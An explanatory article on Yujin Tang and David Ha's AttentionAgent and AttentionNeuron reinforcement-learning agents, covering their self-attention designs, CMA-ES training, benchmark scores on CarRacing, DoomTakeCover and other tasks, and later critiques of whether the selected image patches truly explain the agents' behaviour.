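# Yujin Tang and David Ha's self-interpretable and permutation-invariant agents

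## The two papers and the ideas they build on

AttentionAgent and AttentionNeuron are neural-network designs for small agents that play video games and control simulated machines. Yujin Tang and David Ha developed both in Tokyo at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and Duong Nguyen of Google Japan worked with them on AttentionAgent. Both designs use self-attention, an operation best known from language models, between the sensors and the part of the network that chooses actions.

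Tang, Nguyen and Ha presented AttentionAgent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, in July 2020. Most game-playing agents of the time took in the whole screen. In a blog post on the same work, *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Tang and Ha asked whether an agent might perform better with access to less of it. They also hoped that people could understand such an agent by looking at the few parts of the screen it used. Their guiding analogy was inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing miss others in plain sight.

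A year later, Tang and Ha (2021) introduced AttentionNeuron in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, which NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted as a spotlight paper. They asked whether an agent could keep working without retraining after its sensory inputs were suddenly reordered. The analogy this time is sensory substitution, the brain's ability to use one sense to take in information that normally arrives through another. For example, people can learn to "see" through a grid of electrodes on the tongue, though this takes months of practice. An ordinary neural network generally fails on reordered inputs until somebody retrains it or restores the original order.

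### Reinforcement learning and the two main games

Both papers belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a score instead of from labelled examples. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as an image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action. The environment returns a number, the reward. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and here it is a neural network with a list of weights θ. Training is a search for weights that give a high total reward, on average, over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish):

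f(θ) = average of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The average matters because the games are random, so a policy can do well once by luck. The reward doesn't show the agent which action would have been right, and it may arrive long after the action that led to it. The credit-assignment problem is the task of working out which actions led to a reward.

In CarRacing, the first of the two main test games, the agent controls a car's steering, accelerator and brake to drive it around a randomly generated closed track, seen from above. The agent loses 0.1 points at each time step and earns 1000/n points for each track tile the car visits for the first time, where n is the number of tiles on the track. An episode ends when the car has visited every tile or after 1,000 steps. The game counts as solved if the agent averages more than 900 points over 100 consecutive episodes.

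A car that visits every tile in T steps scores 1000 − 0.1T, so a complete lap that takes the full 1,000 steps earns exactly the threshold of 900. If the car misses one tile, the episode runs to the time limit and the score falls below 900. To solve the game, an agent therefore has to complete nearly every lap, with time to spare. Many researchers had tried the game with deep reinforcement learning, but Tang and colleagues list only three earlier methods that had solved it.

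DoomTakeCover comes from VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter game *Doom*. Monsters across a room launch fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay still. The agent earns one point per step survived, up to 2,100 steps, and the game counts as solved if it averages more than 750 points over 100 episodes. Scores vary widely between episodes for every method tested. Tang and colleagues suspect the game's design is the cause, since an agent that dodges a visible fireball can move into the path of one outside its field of view.

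The 2021 paper uses CarRacing again and adds Atari *Pong*, a simulated four-legged robot, and the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

### Evolving the weights with CMA-ES

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would change the result, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. This works only if every operation in the network responds smoothly to changes in the weights. AttentionAgent ranks the patches of an image by importance and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. This selection does not respond smoothly, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves it as it was but occasionally swaps one patch for another. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the selection changes.

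Tang and his co-authors therefore turned to neuroevolution, which varies and selects whole sets of weights. They used CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, treats the problem as a black box, where the algorithm can submit any list of numbers but learns only its score. For a game-playing agent, one generation runs as follows.

1. The algorithm draws λ candidate weight lists from a bell-shaped distribution, x_k = m + σ·N(0, C). The mean m is the current best guess. The covariance matrix C sets the shape of the cloud of candidates around it, including which weights tend to change together, and the step size σ sets how wide the cloud is.
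2. Each candidate list goes into the policy network, which plays several episodes. The average score is the candidate's fitness.
3. The algorithm ranks the candidates and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best μ of them, m′ = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with the largest weight wᵢ on the top candidate.
4. It estimates a new covariance matrix from the same winners, C′ = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, leaving aside the scale σ. The next cloud then stretches along the directions in which the winners had moved.
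5. It adjusts σ. If the mean has moved the same way for several generations, the steps get longer; if recent moves have cancelled each other out, they get shorter.

Step 4 measures the winners' distances from the old mean m, even though the new mean is already known. Suppose a single weight has mean 0 and candidates at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the two highest score best. The new mean is 1.5. Measured from the old mean, the winners have a variance of 2.5, the same as the whole sample, so the search stays equally wide as it moves. If step 4 used the new mean instead, the variance would fall to 0.25, a tenth of what it was, and the search would narrow just as it had found a promising direction.

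These steps need only the order of the scores, not derivatives, so the network can include a sorting operation. The credit-assignment problem also disappears, because each candidate gets one total score for its whole performance. But training takes many episodes. Tang and colleagues used 256 candidates per generation and averaged each one's score over 16 episodes in CarRacing and 5 in DoomTakeCover. One generation of CarRacing thus takes 4,096 episodes, and the agent needed up to 1,000 generations, or about four million episodes, to reach the required score. The episodes are independent, though, so many machines can share them.

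The covariance matrix confines CMA-ES to small networks. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of their number. A network of about 3,700 weights, the size of AttentionAgent, needs a matrix with 6.7 million distinct entries. One of the older agents in the comparison, with 4.7 million weights, would need about 11 trillion. According to *CMA-ES with Optimal Covariance Update and Storage Complexity*, a paper in the NeurIPS proceedings, updating and storing this matrix dominates the running time and memory of each iteration. Tang and Ha later wrote a textbook with Sebastian Risi and Risto Miikkulainen. Its chapter *The Basics* recommends CMA-ES for fewer than a thousand parameters and describes it as usable, with patience, up to about 10,000.

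Besides storing all those entries, the algorithm has to learn them from a limited number of candidates. Hansen reports that a reliable estimate from a single generation takes at least four candidates per weight, even in the simple case where the true distribution is round. AttentionAgent would need nearly 15,000 candidates, far more than its 256. The full algorithm therefore blends each new estimate into the old matrix, so that information builds up over many generations. An agent trained this way has to be small, which is very hard to achieve when it takes in images, and self-attention helped make it possible.

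### Self-attention

Self-attention takes a set of n elements, which may be words, pixels or patches of an image, and computes how much each one should count for each of the others. Write the elements as the rows of a matrix X. Three trained matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, turn every element into a query, a key and a value:

Q = XW_q, K = XW_k, V = XW_v

Y = AV, where A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Its entry in row i and column j is large when the query of element i and the key of element j point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps these scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function then turns each row into positive shares that add up to one, which gives the attention matrix A. For example, a row of scores 2, 1 and 0 becomes roughly 0.67, 0.24 and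 0.09. The values carry the content, and each row of the output Y is an average of all the values, weighted by the corresponding row of A.

Attention multiplies each input by a matrix computed from that input, whereas an ordinary network layer uses the same matrix for every input once training ends. Attention also applies the same W_q, W_k and W_v to every element, so the number of trained weights does not depend on the number of elements.

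AttentionAgent leaves the values out of this formula and uses the attention matrix only to rank patches. AttentionNeuron keeps the values but replaces the queries with a set that does not depend on the observation, so reordering the inputs does not change its output.

### Indirect encoding

The 2020 paper connects self-attention with indirect encoding, an older idea in neuroevolution. In a direct encoding, each number that evolution varies corresponds to one weight in the network. An indirect encoding uses a smaller set of numbers and a rule that expands them into the full network. Researchers call the compact description the genotype and the finished network the phenotype, terms borrowed from biology.

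In *Indirect encodings*, another chapter of the textbook, Tang, Ha and their co-authors illustrate the difference with a four-legged robot. Knowing how to move one leg is useful for moving the other three. With a direct encoding, evolution still has to discover the control of each leg separately, whereas an indirect encoding can store the solution once and repeat it with variations. One earlier method, Compressed Network Search, stored a large weight matrix as a short list of cosine coefficients, much as JPEG stores a picture. But short descriptions can produce only a small fraction of all possible networks, and evolution will never find good solutions that lie outside that fraction.

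Tang and colleagues argue that self-attention fits this scheme. Without the trained matrices W_q and W_k, the comparison of elements reduces to XXᵀ, which has no adjustable numbers and records which elements resemble each other. W_q and W_k adapt this fixed measure of resemblance to the task. They are the genotype, and the attention matrix is the phenotype. In AttentionAgent, about 1,200 trained numbers generate a matrix of almost 280,000 entries for every frame of the game. The possible solutions are also restricted, because queries and keys have only four components each, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has rank four at most, however many patches there are.

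This argument is now established enough to appear in the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The chapter on indirect encoding covers cell growth, rewriting grammars and hypernetworks (networks that generate the weights of other networks), then ends with a section titled "Self-attention as dynamic indirect encoding". "Dynamic" means that the generated weights change with the input, whereas most older encodings produced a network once and left it unchanged. MIT Press publishes the book, and Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, announced a free online edition that November, with print to follow in 2026. Tang and Ha have since moved to Sakana AI, a Tokyo AI company that helped fund the book.

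The classification rests on an analogy between attention matrices and weight matrices, which fits AttentionNeuron better than AttentionAgent. In the general formula, the attention matrix multiplies the values just as a weight matrix multiplies its input, which is a good reason to regard its entries as weights. AttentionNeuron does this multiplication, and Tang and Ha describe its attention as a form of adaptive weights. AttentionAgent instead adds up the columns of the matrix to rank the patches and then discards the matrix, so the 280,000 generated entries are more like scores than like the connections of a large network.

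## The attention bottleneck and what the selected patches explain

In AttentionAgent, an attention module picks ten small patches from the current image, and a controller turns their positions into an action. The controller receives nothing else from the image, and this restriction is the attention bottleneck. Tang, Nguyen and Ha called the agent "self-interpretable" because a person can look at the same ten patches.

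### From image to action

Every frame of the game goes through the same steps.

1. The program shrinks the frame to 96 × 96 pixels and scales the colour values to between 0 and 1.
2. A 7 × 7 window slides over the image in steps of four pixels. It fits 23 positions across and 23 down, which gives 529 patches, each overlapping its neighbours by three pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch holds 147 numbers.
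3. Two trained matrices turn each patch into a query and a key of four numbers each. The program compares all the queries with all the keys and applies softmax to each row, which gives a 529 × 529 attention matrix.
4. The sum of each column is the importance of the corresponding patch.
5. The program sorts the patches by importance and keeps the top ten (K = 10).
6. The centre of each selected patch becomes two coordinates between 0 and 1. These 20 numbers go to the controller, an LSTM with 16 units, which produces the action.

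Tang and colleagues describe the attention matrix as a vote. Each row adds up to one, so each patch has one vote to divide among all the patches, including itself. With only three patches, the matrix might look like this:

| | For patch 1 | For patch 2 | For patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Vote of patch 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Vote of patch 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
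| Total | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If K is 1, the agent selects patch 2. If K is 2, it selects patches 2 and 3.

The agent leaves out positional encoding, which normally gives self-attention the position of each element. The attention module therefore ranks patches by their colours alone, and two identical patches in different corners of the screen get the same total score. The controller receives the positions of the selected patches but not their contents. Tang and colleagues were surprised that positions were enough. They attribute this to the two parts evolving together. If the attention module reliably picks out fireballs, the controller can treat each position as the position of a fireball. The design also allows richer inputs, such as a histogram of the colours in each patch, but they chose positions for simplicity.

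Tang and colleagues trained AttentionAgent with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, because ordinary top-K selection provides no useful gradients for gradient descent. Evolution was a convenient choice, but top-K selection did not strictly require it. *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition* presents a form of top-K selection that does have useful gradients, and uses it to train networks for tasks such as recognising traffic signs.

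### Size and scores

AttentionAgent has 3,667 trained parameters, 1,184 in the attention module and 2,483 in the controller. Tang and colleagues compared it with four other methods. The "world model" agent first learns to compress game images and predict what comes next, then trains a small controller on the result. A genetic algorithm and Deep Innovation Protection both evolve all the weights of that architecture. The fourth method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a gradient-based reinforcement-learning algorithm. The scores are averages over 100 episodes, with standard deviations.

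| Method | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to solve the game | | 900 | 750 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | not reported |
| Deep Innovation Protection | 4,733,485 | not reported | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | not reported |
| AttentionAgent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |

AttentionAgent has the highest average in both games, but its 33-point lead over the world model in DoomTakeCover could easily be due to chance. Scores in that game vary so much that two equally good agents, each tested on 100 episodes, would typically differ by about 80 points. The 8-point lead in CarRacing is less likely to be due to chance, since it is about three times the difference chance would typically produce. Neither comparison accounts for luck in training, because the standard deviations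 describe only the variation between test episodes.

The abstract also says the agent has "at least 1000x fewer parameters than existing methods". This is true relative to the world model and the two methods that share its architecture, which have about 1,290 times as many parameters, but the PPO agent has only about 122 times as many. One could defend the claim by restricting it to methods that had solved one of the games, since PPO scored below 900 in CarRacing. But the PPO agent was a modest point of comparison. Tang and colleagues based it on the better of two existing solutions they found by searching online forums and GitHub.

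AttentionAgent has fewer parameters than the world model mostly because of how it processes images. The world model uses 4.35 million parameters to compress images, while its controller has 867, about a third as many as AttentionAgent's.

### Testing the interpretability claim

Tang and Ha wrote that displaying the selected patches offers a glimpse of how the agent makes decisions and helps developers to debug it. The claim rests on three premises:

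- The controller receives only the positions of the selected patches.
- People can see those patches.
- Those patches drive the agent's action.

If all three hold, a person watching the patches can see what the agent bases its decisions on.

By design, the controller receives only the positions of the selected patches from the current frame. The rest of the image still has an indirect influence, because unselected patches also vote. Suppose that patch 1 in the example had divided its vote as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The totals would then be 0.4, 1.2 and 1.4, and patch 3 would win instead of patch 2. Patch 1 would have decided the result despite having the lowest total, and a display of the winning patch would not show this. A change in a part of the screen that the display does not highlight can therefore change the action.

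The controller also has a memory. Tang and Ha illustrate its role with a baseball batter, who has to follow the ball over time to predict where it will be. The same ten positions can lead to different actions depending on earlier frames, so a still image with ten highlighted patches leaves out part of what the controller uses.

Tang and colleagues draw the selected patches in white over the game image, with more important patches more opaque, and most of the choices look sensible. In CarRacing, the agent selects patches along the edge of the road and shifts its attention to bends before steering into them. It favours the left edge, which the researchers attribute to the car always driving anticlockwise around a closed loop. In DoomTakeCover, it selects fireballs and monsters, and also the side wall when it gets near a corner.

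To check these impressions, they collected the patches with the highest 5% of importance scores from 20 test episodes and plotted histograms of the scores. The distributions were similar across episodes. In samples from different parts of the range, the highest-scoring patches showed the red and white markers at bends in the road and the fire in DoomTakeCover. Patches around the 5% mark showed road edges and wall textures, and patches with almost no importance were mostly featureless.

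The attention module therefore tends to select patches that matter in the game. But a module that selected bright or busy patches might produce much the same ranking, since the important objects in both games stand out from plain surroundings. "Importance" here means only how many votes a patch received from other patches, and the controller sends no signal back to the attention module about which patches are useful. A highly ranked patch can therefore have little effect on the action. The display also shows a person more than the controller receives, such as a picture of a fireball where the controller gets only two coordinates.

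The hardest premise to establish is that the selected patches drive the action. The best evidence is a test in which Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real road. The agent's attention moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it.

The selected patches are harder to interpret in DoomTakeCover, where the agent also selects patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as anchors for estimating its distance from the fireballs. This is possible, but the portrait never moves, so its coordinates are the same in every frame, and the controller already has trained constants and would not need a patch to supply another. Perhaps the panel fills places in the top ten when there are few fireballs on the screen, which would give the controller indirect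 information about how many there are. Covering the panel and measuring the score would help show whether the panel affects performance.

Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues later interpreted the same behaviour differently in *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World* (2022). They trained the same kind of agent to navigate 3D mazes, judged its patch selection by eye, and regarded attention to the score panel and to patterns on the walls as distraction. When they added depth information to the images, the agent paid less attention to both and more to apples, floors and the corners of walls. Displaying the selected patches helped them debug the agent, but it could not show whether a panel at the bottom of the screen was an anchor or a distraction.

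### Driving by looking away from the road

The 2020 paper contains the clearest warning against taking the patches at face value. Tang and colleagues replaced the grass around the CarRacing track with random noise. An agent trained on the normal game failed completely, with an average score of −58. They then trained agents from scratch on the noisy version, using different numbers of patches.

| Patches selected (K) | Score on the noisy track |
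|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

None of these agents solved the game, but in an episode that runs to the time limit, their three averages correspond to visiting about 55%, 68% and 76% of the track. They did this even though their attention modules selected only patches of noise.

The controllers seem to have learned to steer away from the selected patches. Tang and Ha suggest that they estimate where the lane is from the number of patches on the left and right of the screen. This would explain why the score rises with K, since more patches of noise give a better outline of the gap where the road is. (In the mazes of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which had no such noise, agents with fewer patches scored higher.)

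All three premises can hold for these agents: the controller receives only the selected positions, people can see the patches, and the patches very probably drive the action. Even so, knowing which inputs a controller receives is not enough to know how it uses them. A person who saw the display would probably conclude that the agent was distracted and had missed the road, when in fact it was using the patches to tell where not to drive.

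### An agent that ignores the fireballs

AttentionAgent selects patches on fireballs in DoomTakeCover, but Pinto and Tavares (2025) give a reason to doubt that it sees the fireballs and dodges them. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, they replaced the square patches with "proto-objects", connected regions of similar colour. Their program reduces the image to at most eight colours, finds these regions, and describes each one by 11 numbers, including its colour, position and size. A typical frame has 11 to 13 regions, compared with 529 patches. The smallest version of their agent has 1,406 parameters, 62% fewer than AttentionAgent, and its controller receives the coordinates of just one region.

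Pinto and Tavares also retrained the patch-based agent for a fair comparison. Their hardware could not handle the original training budget, so they halved the numbers of candidates, generations and episodes per candidate. They estimate that this left about an eighth of the original episodes for CarRacing. Training still took 97 hours, even though the agent is small. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the average over 400 episodes, so they are not comparable with the standard deviations given earlier.

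| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, retrained | 3,667 | 888.69 ± 5.84 | 959.27 ± 58.85 |
| One proto-object | 1,406 | 910.39 ± 1.28 | 930.68 ± 57.19 |
| Ten proto-objects | 2,671 | not reported | 1192.82 ± 75.26 |

On this budget, the patch-based agent fell just short of solving CarRacing, while the smaller agent solved it. In DoomTakeCover, the difference between the two agents was not statistically significant.

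The one-region agent reached its DoomTakeCover score without reacting to fireballs, which it could not detect because they disappeared when the program reduced the number of colours. It tracked the rightmost monster on the screen and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because monsters aim at the agent's current position, so an agent that keeps moving is usually somewhere else when the fireball arrives.

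Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch-based agent might be doing the same, with a controller that relies mainly on rhythmic movement and ignores the coordinates of the fireballs. This is a conjecture based only on the two agents' similar scores, which different strategies could produce. There is also some evidence against it. The version with ten proto-objects seemed to react more to fireballs and scored over 200 points more than either of the others. But it also had a larger attention module and a different image filter, so the improvement may have other causes. The original AttentionAgent scored 1125 after longer training and may have learned something the retrained copy did not.

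The result weakens the usual explanation even if the conjecture is wrong. An agent can score well above the 750 points needed to solve the game without seeing any fireballs, so a high score is not evidence that AttentionAgent uses the fireballs it selects.

### Attention as explanation

Language researchers had begun to argue about the same problem a year before AttentionAgent appeared. Jain and Wallace examined networks that use attention to weigh the words of a text in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). The attention weights often did not match other measures of which words mattered. They could also find very different weights that led to the same prediction, and they concluded that standard attention does not provide a meaningful explanation.

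Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that attention disagreed with other measures but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, independently of the network that normally computes them, and had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They then tested how useful the ordinary and alternative weights were to a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the ordinary weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the ordinary weights had evidently captured something about which words mattered. On one of the four datasets, however, both sets did equally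 well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer *an* explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

This criticism applies only partly to AttentionAgent. In the language networks, every word contributes to the output in proportion to its weight, so the meaning of a low weight is unclear. AttentionAgent keeps only the ten highest-weighted patches, and the positions of the others do not reach the controller directly. Once the program has ranked the patches, their exact weights no longer matter. But the cut-off determines only what the controller receives, and the agents trained on noise show how much this leaves unexplained.

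In reinforcement learning, the closest parallel is the dispute over saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had made about game-playing agents based on such maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence, and none of the nine that relied on attention did.

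Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the games. In *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*, the saliency maps highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player's character. To test whether the agent used the score to find its way, the researchers froze the displayed score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. The maps hardly changed, but the agent's performance fell by a different amount with each change. The display did affect the agent, and the maps didn't show how. The researchers recommended using saliency maps to explore possible explanations and experiments to test them.

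Recent work has largely settled on this position. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the network does. They consider attention maps a good source of hypotheses, but argue that only interventions such as removing a component can show what drives the behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) apply a similar standard to game-playing agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They combine saliency measurements with tests of behaviour because the measurements cannot establish that a policy uses a feature.

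Papers still disagree about how well attention explains a model without such tests. A physics paper, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of how a model works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring the influence of inputs, is more cautious and stresses that different attention patterns can produce nearly identical predictions.

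By the stricter standard, the fake lane in CarRacing is good evidence, because Tang and colleagues changed the scene and the car followed the agent's attention. The explanation that AttentionAgent dodges the fireballs it selects still needs a test of this kind. Such a test is easy to design because the controller receives only 20 numbers about the current frame. A researcher could replace the fireballs' coordinates with coordinates from another episode and leave the other inputs unchanged. If the agent still survived for about 1,100 steps, Pinto and Tavares would probably be right about its rhythmic movement. If its score fell sharply, that would mean the controller uses the fireball patches.

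## Permutation invariance: agents that ignore the order of their inputs

AttentionAgent's controller acts on the coordinates of the selected patches, which would mean little if someone rearranged parts of the screen. AttentionNeuron, the input layer that Tang and Ha introduced in 2021, removes this dependence on a fixed arrangement. It turns a list of sensor readings into a fixed-size code that stays the same regardless of the list's order. An ordinary policy network then uses this code to choose actions.

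### Invariance, equivariance and shuffled training

A function f is permutation invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every input x and every reordering s of its entries. Adding up a list of numbers is an example. A function that always returns zero is also permutation invariant, so the difficulty is finding an invariant function that still carries useful information.

A related property is permutation equivariance, h(x[s]) = h(x)[s], which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Doubling every number in a list is equivariant. So is ordinary self-attention without positional encoding, because it produces one output for each input. Equivariance suits a team of identical robots, where each robot should keep its own command when the team is listed in a different order. A single car needs invariance, because reordering its sensor inputs should not change which command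 goes to the steering and which goes to the brake.

Another approach is to train an ordinary network on shuffled inputs in the hope that it learns to handle any order, but the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Five inputs have 120 orders, and the 28 inputs of the simulated Ant robot have about 3 × 10²⁹. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, compare this with training an image classifier on rotated pictures. A network can't interpolate between two orders the way a classifier can between two angles, because there is no meaningful halfway point.

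Training agents to be consistent across input orders can also have unwanted effects. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) trained teams of simulated agents with a penalty for responding to the order in which the team was listed. In teams of three, a weak penalty cut the share of actions that changed after a random reordering from 50% to 20%, but the share of time steps in which all three agents chose the same action rose from 19% to 74%. In a single training run with four agents, the same penalty made them choose identical actions at every step, so they were perfectly consistent, but only trivially. AttentionNeuron needs no such penalty because the structure of its calculation makes it invariant, even if training uses only one order.

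### How AttentionNeuron works

The layer repeats four steps for every observation.

1. It divides the observation into N parts and gives each part to a sensory neuron. The sensory neurons are copies of one small network with shared weights, so no weight belongs to a particular input.
2. Each sensory neuron computes a key from its input and the agent's previous action, and a value from its input alone.
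3. The layer compares every key with a fixed set of M queries. Each comparison produces a weight.
4. For each query, the layer multiplies the values by their weights and adds them up. The M results form the code.

In matrix form, the code is

m = σ((QW_q)(KW_k)ᵀ / √d) VW_v

where σ is softmax in the image-based games and tanh in the other two tasks. In ordinary self-attention, the inputs generate the queries as well, so the rows of the output move when the inputs do. The Set Transformer, an earlier network for unordered data, replaced those queries with trained vectors that do not depend on the input. Tang and Ha adopted this idea but used fixed positional encodings, multiplied by a trained matrix, because they found that these produced more distinct codes. The encodings number the rows of the code and carry no information about the positions of the inputs.

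| Task | Sensory neurons | Input to each neuron | Queries | Numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | one number | 16 | 16 |
| Ant | 28 | one number | 32 | 32 |
| Pong | 196 | 6 × 6 patch from four frames | 400 | 400 × 32 |
| CarRacing | 256 | 6 × 6 patch from four frames | 1,024 | 1,024 × 16 |

A small example shows why the order of the inputs does not affect the output. One query equal to 1 attends to three inputs with keys 0, ln 2 and ln 3 and values 6, 3 and 2. Softmax raises e to the power of each key, which gives 1, 2 and 3, and divides each result by their total. The weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the output is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the inputs are reordered so that the values are 2, 6, 3 and the keys are ln 3, 0, ln 2, each value keeps its own weight and the output is still 3.

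An ordinary layer attaches its weights to positions in its input list. With fixed weights of 1, 2 and 3, the values 6, 3 and 2 give 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, but the same values in the order 2, 6, 3 give 2 + 12 + 9 = 23.

Since nothing labels the inputs, the keys have to distinguish them. A reading of 0.3 could be the cart's position or its speed. In cart-pole and Ant, the key comes from an LSTM, which builds up a history of each input. History may not be enough for the Ant, because its joint angles and velocities lie in the same numerical range and change in similar patterns. The previous action also helps distinguish them, since a joint responds to the commands sent to its own motor. For images, Tang and Ha used the differences between four consecutive frames, combined with the previous action, which takes less computation than an LSTM.

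### Scores with shuffled, extra and missing inputs

In the cart-pole task, the agent receives the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is turning. Tang and Ha used a hard version with widely varying starting conditions and evolved both AttentionNeuron and an ordinary two-layer network with CMA-ES. The scores below are averages over 1,000 episodes, with standard deviations.

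| Network | Normal order | Shuffled | Every input twice | Five noise channels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on 5 inputs | 593 ± 433 | 38 ± 120 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Ordinary, trained on 10 inputs | cannot run | not reported | 593 ± 433 | 137 ± 242 |
| AttentionNeuron, trained on 5 inputs | 472 ± 426 | 471 ± 426 | 471 ± 425 | 461 ± 410 |

Shuffling the inputs destroys the ordinary network's performance but does not affect AttentionNeuron's. In the normal order, however, AttentionNeuron scores about 20% lower than the ordinary network. Tang and Ha attribute this to the time the sensory neurons need to identify their signals at the start of each episode, although they did not test that explanation separately.

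The result with duplicated inputs is weaker evidence than it looks. With tanh weights, ten inputs made of five identical pairs produce exactly twice the original code, and Tang and Ha multiplied the code by 0.5 in this test. The agent therefore received the same code as before, so its score could hardly have changed. The noise test is more demanding because halving the code also halves the contribution of the real signals. The blog post *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021) also describes an agent that still performed the task with ten noise channels among its 15 inputs.

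The Ant task rewards a four-legged robot for walking forward as fast as possible. An ordinary network scored 2700, but only 232 with shuffled inputs. An evolved AttentionNeuron agent scored 2576 with shuffled inputs, less than 5% below the ordinary network's unshuffled score.

Tang and Ha also tried behaviour cloning, which trains a new network to imitate the actions of an existing one. They used the ordinary network as the teacher. A clone the same size as the evolved agent averaged only 2034, with a standard deviation of 948. A larger clone averaged 2579, matching the evolved agent, but its standard deviation was 457, compared with 75 for the evolved agent. Cloning is gradient-based, so it can train networks too large for CMA-ES, which made it useful for Pong.

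In Pong, the code forms a 20 × 20 grid that goes to a convolutional network, which is designed for images. The cloned agent consistently won 21–0, the best possible score, on a shuffled screen. Tang and Ha then trained an agent with 80% of the patches removed. It rarely won under those conditions but did fairly well when it received the whole screen. Tang and Ha report that an agent trained with 70% removed matched the game's built-in opponent under those conditions and won every game when it received all the patches.

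Training the evolved agents took a lot of computation. Tang and Ha used 256 processors for three days on cart-pole, five on Ant and ten on CarRacing. Each generation took 4,096 episodes, so training took about 57 million episodes for cart-pole (14,000 generations) and about 16 million for CarRacing (4,000 generations). The CarRacing total is four times AttentionAgent's maximum in that game. Cloning took five days for Ant and one for Pong on a single graphics processor, not counting the training of the teacher. Tang and Ha did not try to reduce the number of episodes.

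### Reshuffling during an episode

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Tang and Ha write that their agents can keep working even when their inputs are reshuffled several times in an episode. How well this claim holds depends on the task and how often the order changes.

| Time steps between reshuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 ± 146 | 2053 ± 225 | −20 ± 1 | 732 ± 161 |
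| 50 | 163 ± 198 | 2319 ± 188 | −20 ± 2 | 772 ± 163 |
| 100 | 242 ± 254 | 2406 ± 178 | −10 ± 12 | 768 ± 167 |
| 200 | 318 ± 310 | 2493 ± 105 | −2 ± 17 | 774 ± 182 |
| 500 | 407 ± 380 | 2548 ± 87 | 18 ± 9 | 805 ± 158 |
| No reshuffling | 472 ± 426 | 2576 ± 75 | 21 ± 0 | 801 ± 147 |

When the inputs are reshuffled every 25 steps, the Ant agent keeps 80% of its score and the CarRacing agent keeps 91%. The cart-pole agent keeps only 23%, and the Pong agent loses almost every point. The Pong agent does well when the inputs are reshuffled every 500 steps, but a game lasts about 2,500 steps, so it includes only about four reshuffles. Tang and Ha's demonstration page shows the Pong agent with inputs reshuffled every 500 steps and the Ant agent with inputs reshuffled every 100 frames, and both do well.

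These losses are consistent with the proof of invariance, which covers only a single calculation. In cart-pole and Ant, each sensory neuron also has a memory of earlier inputs, and its key depends on both that memory and the current input. Tang and Ha do not discuss this explanation, but it follows from their equations. The sum stays the same if the inputs and memories move together, but a reshuffle in mid-episode moves only the inputs. A neuron that has been receiving the cart's position may suddenly receive the pole's speed, and its key then mixes the two signals until its memory adjusts. An order that stays fixed for the whole episode does not cause this problem, because all the neurons start with the same memory.

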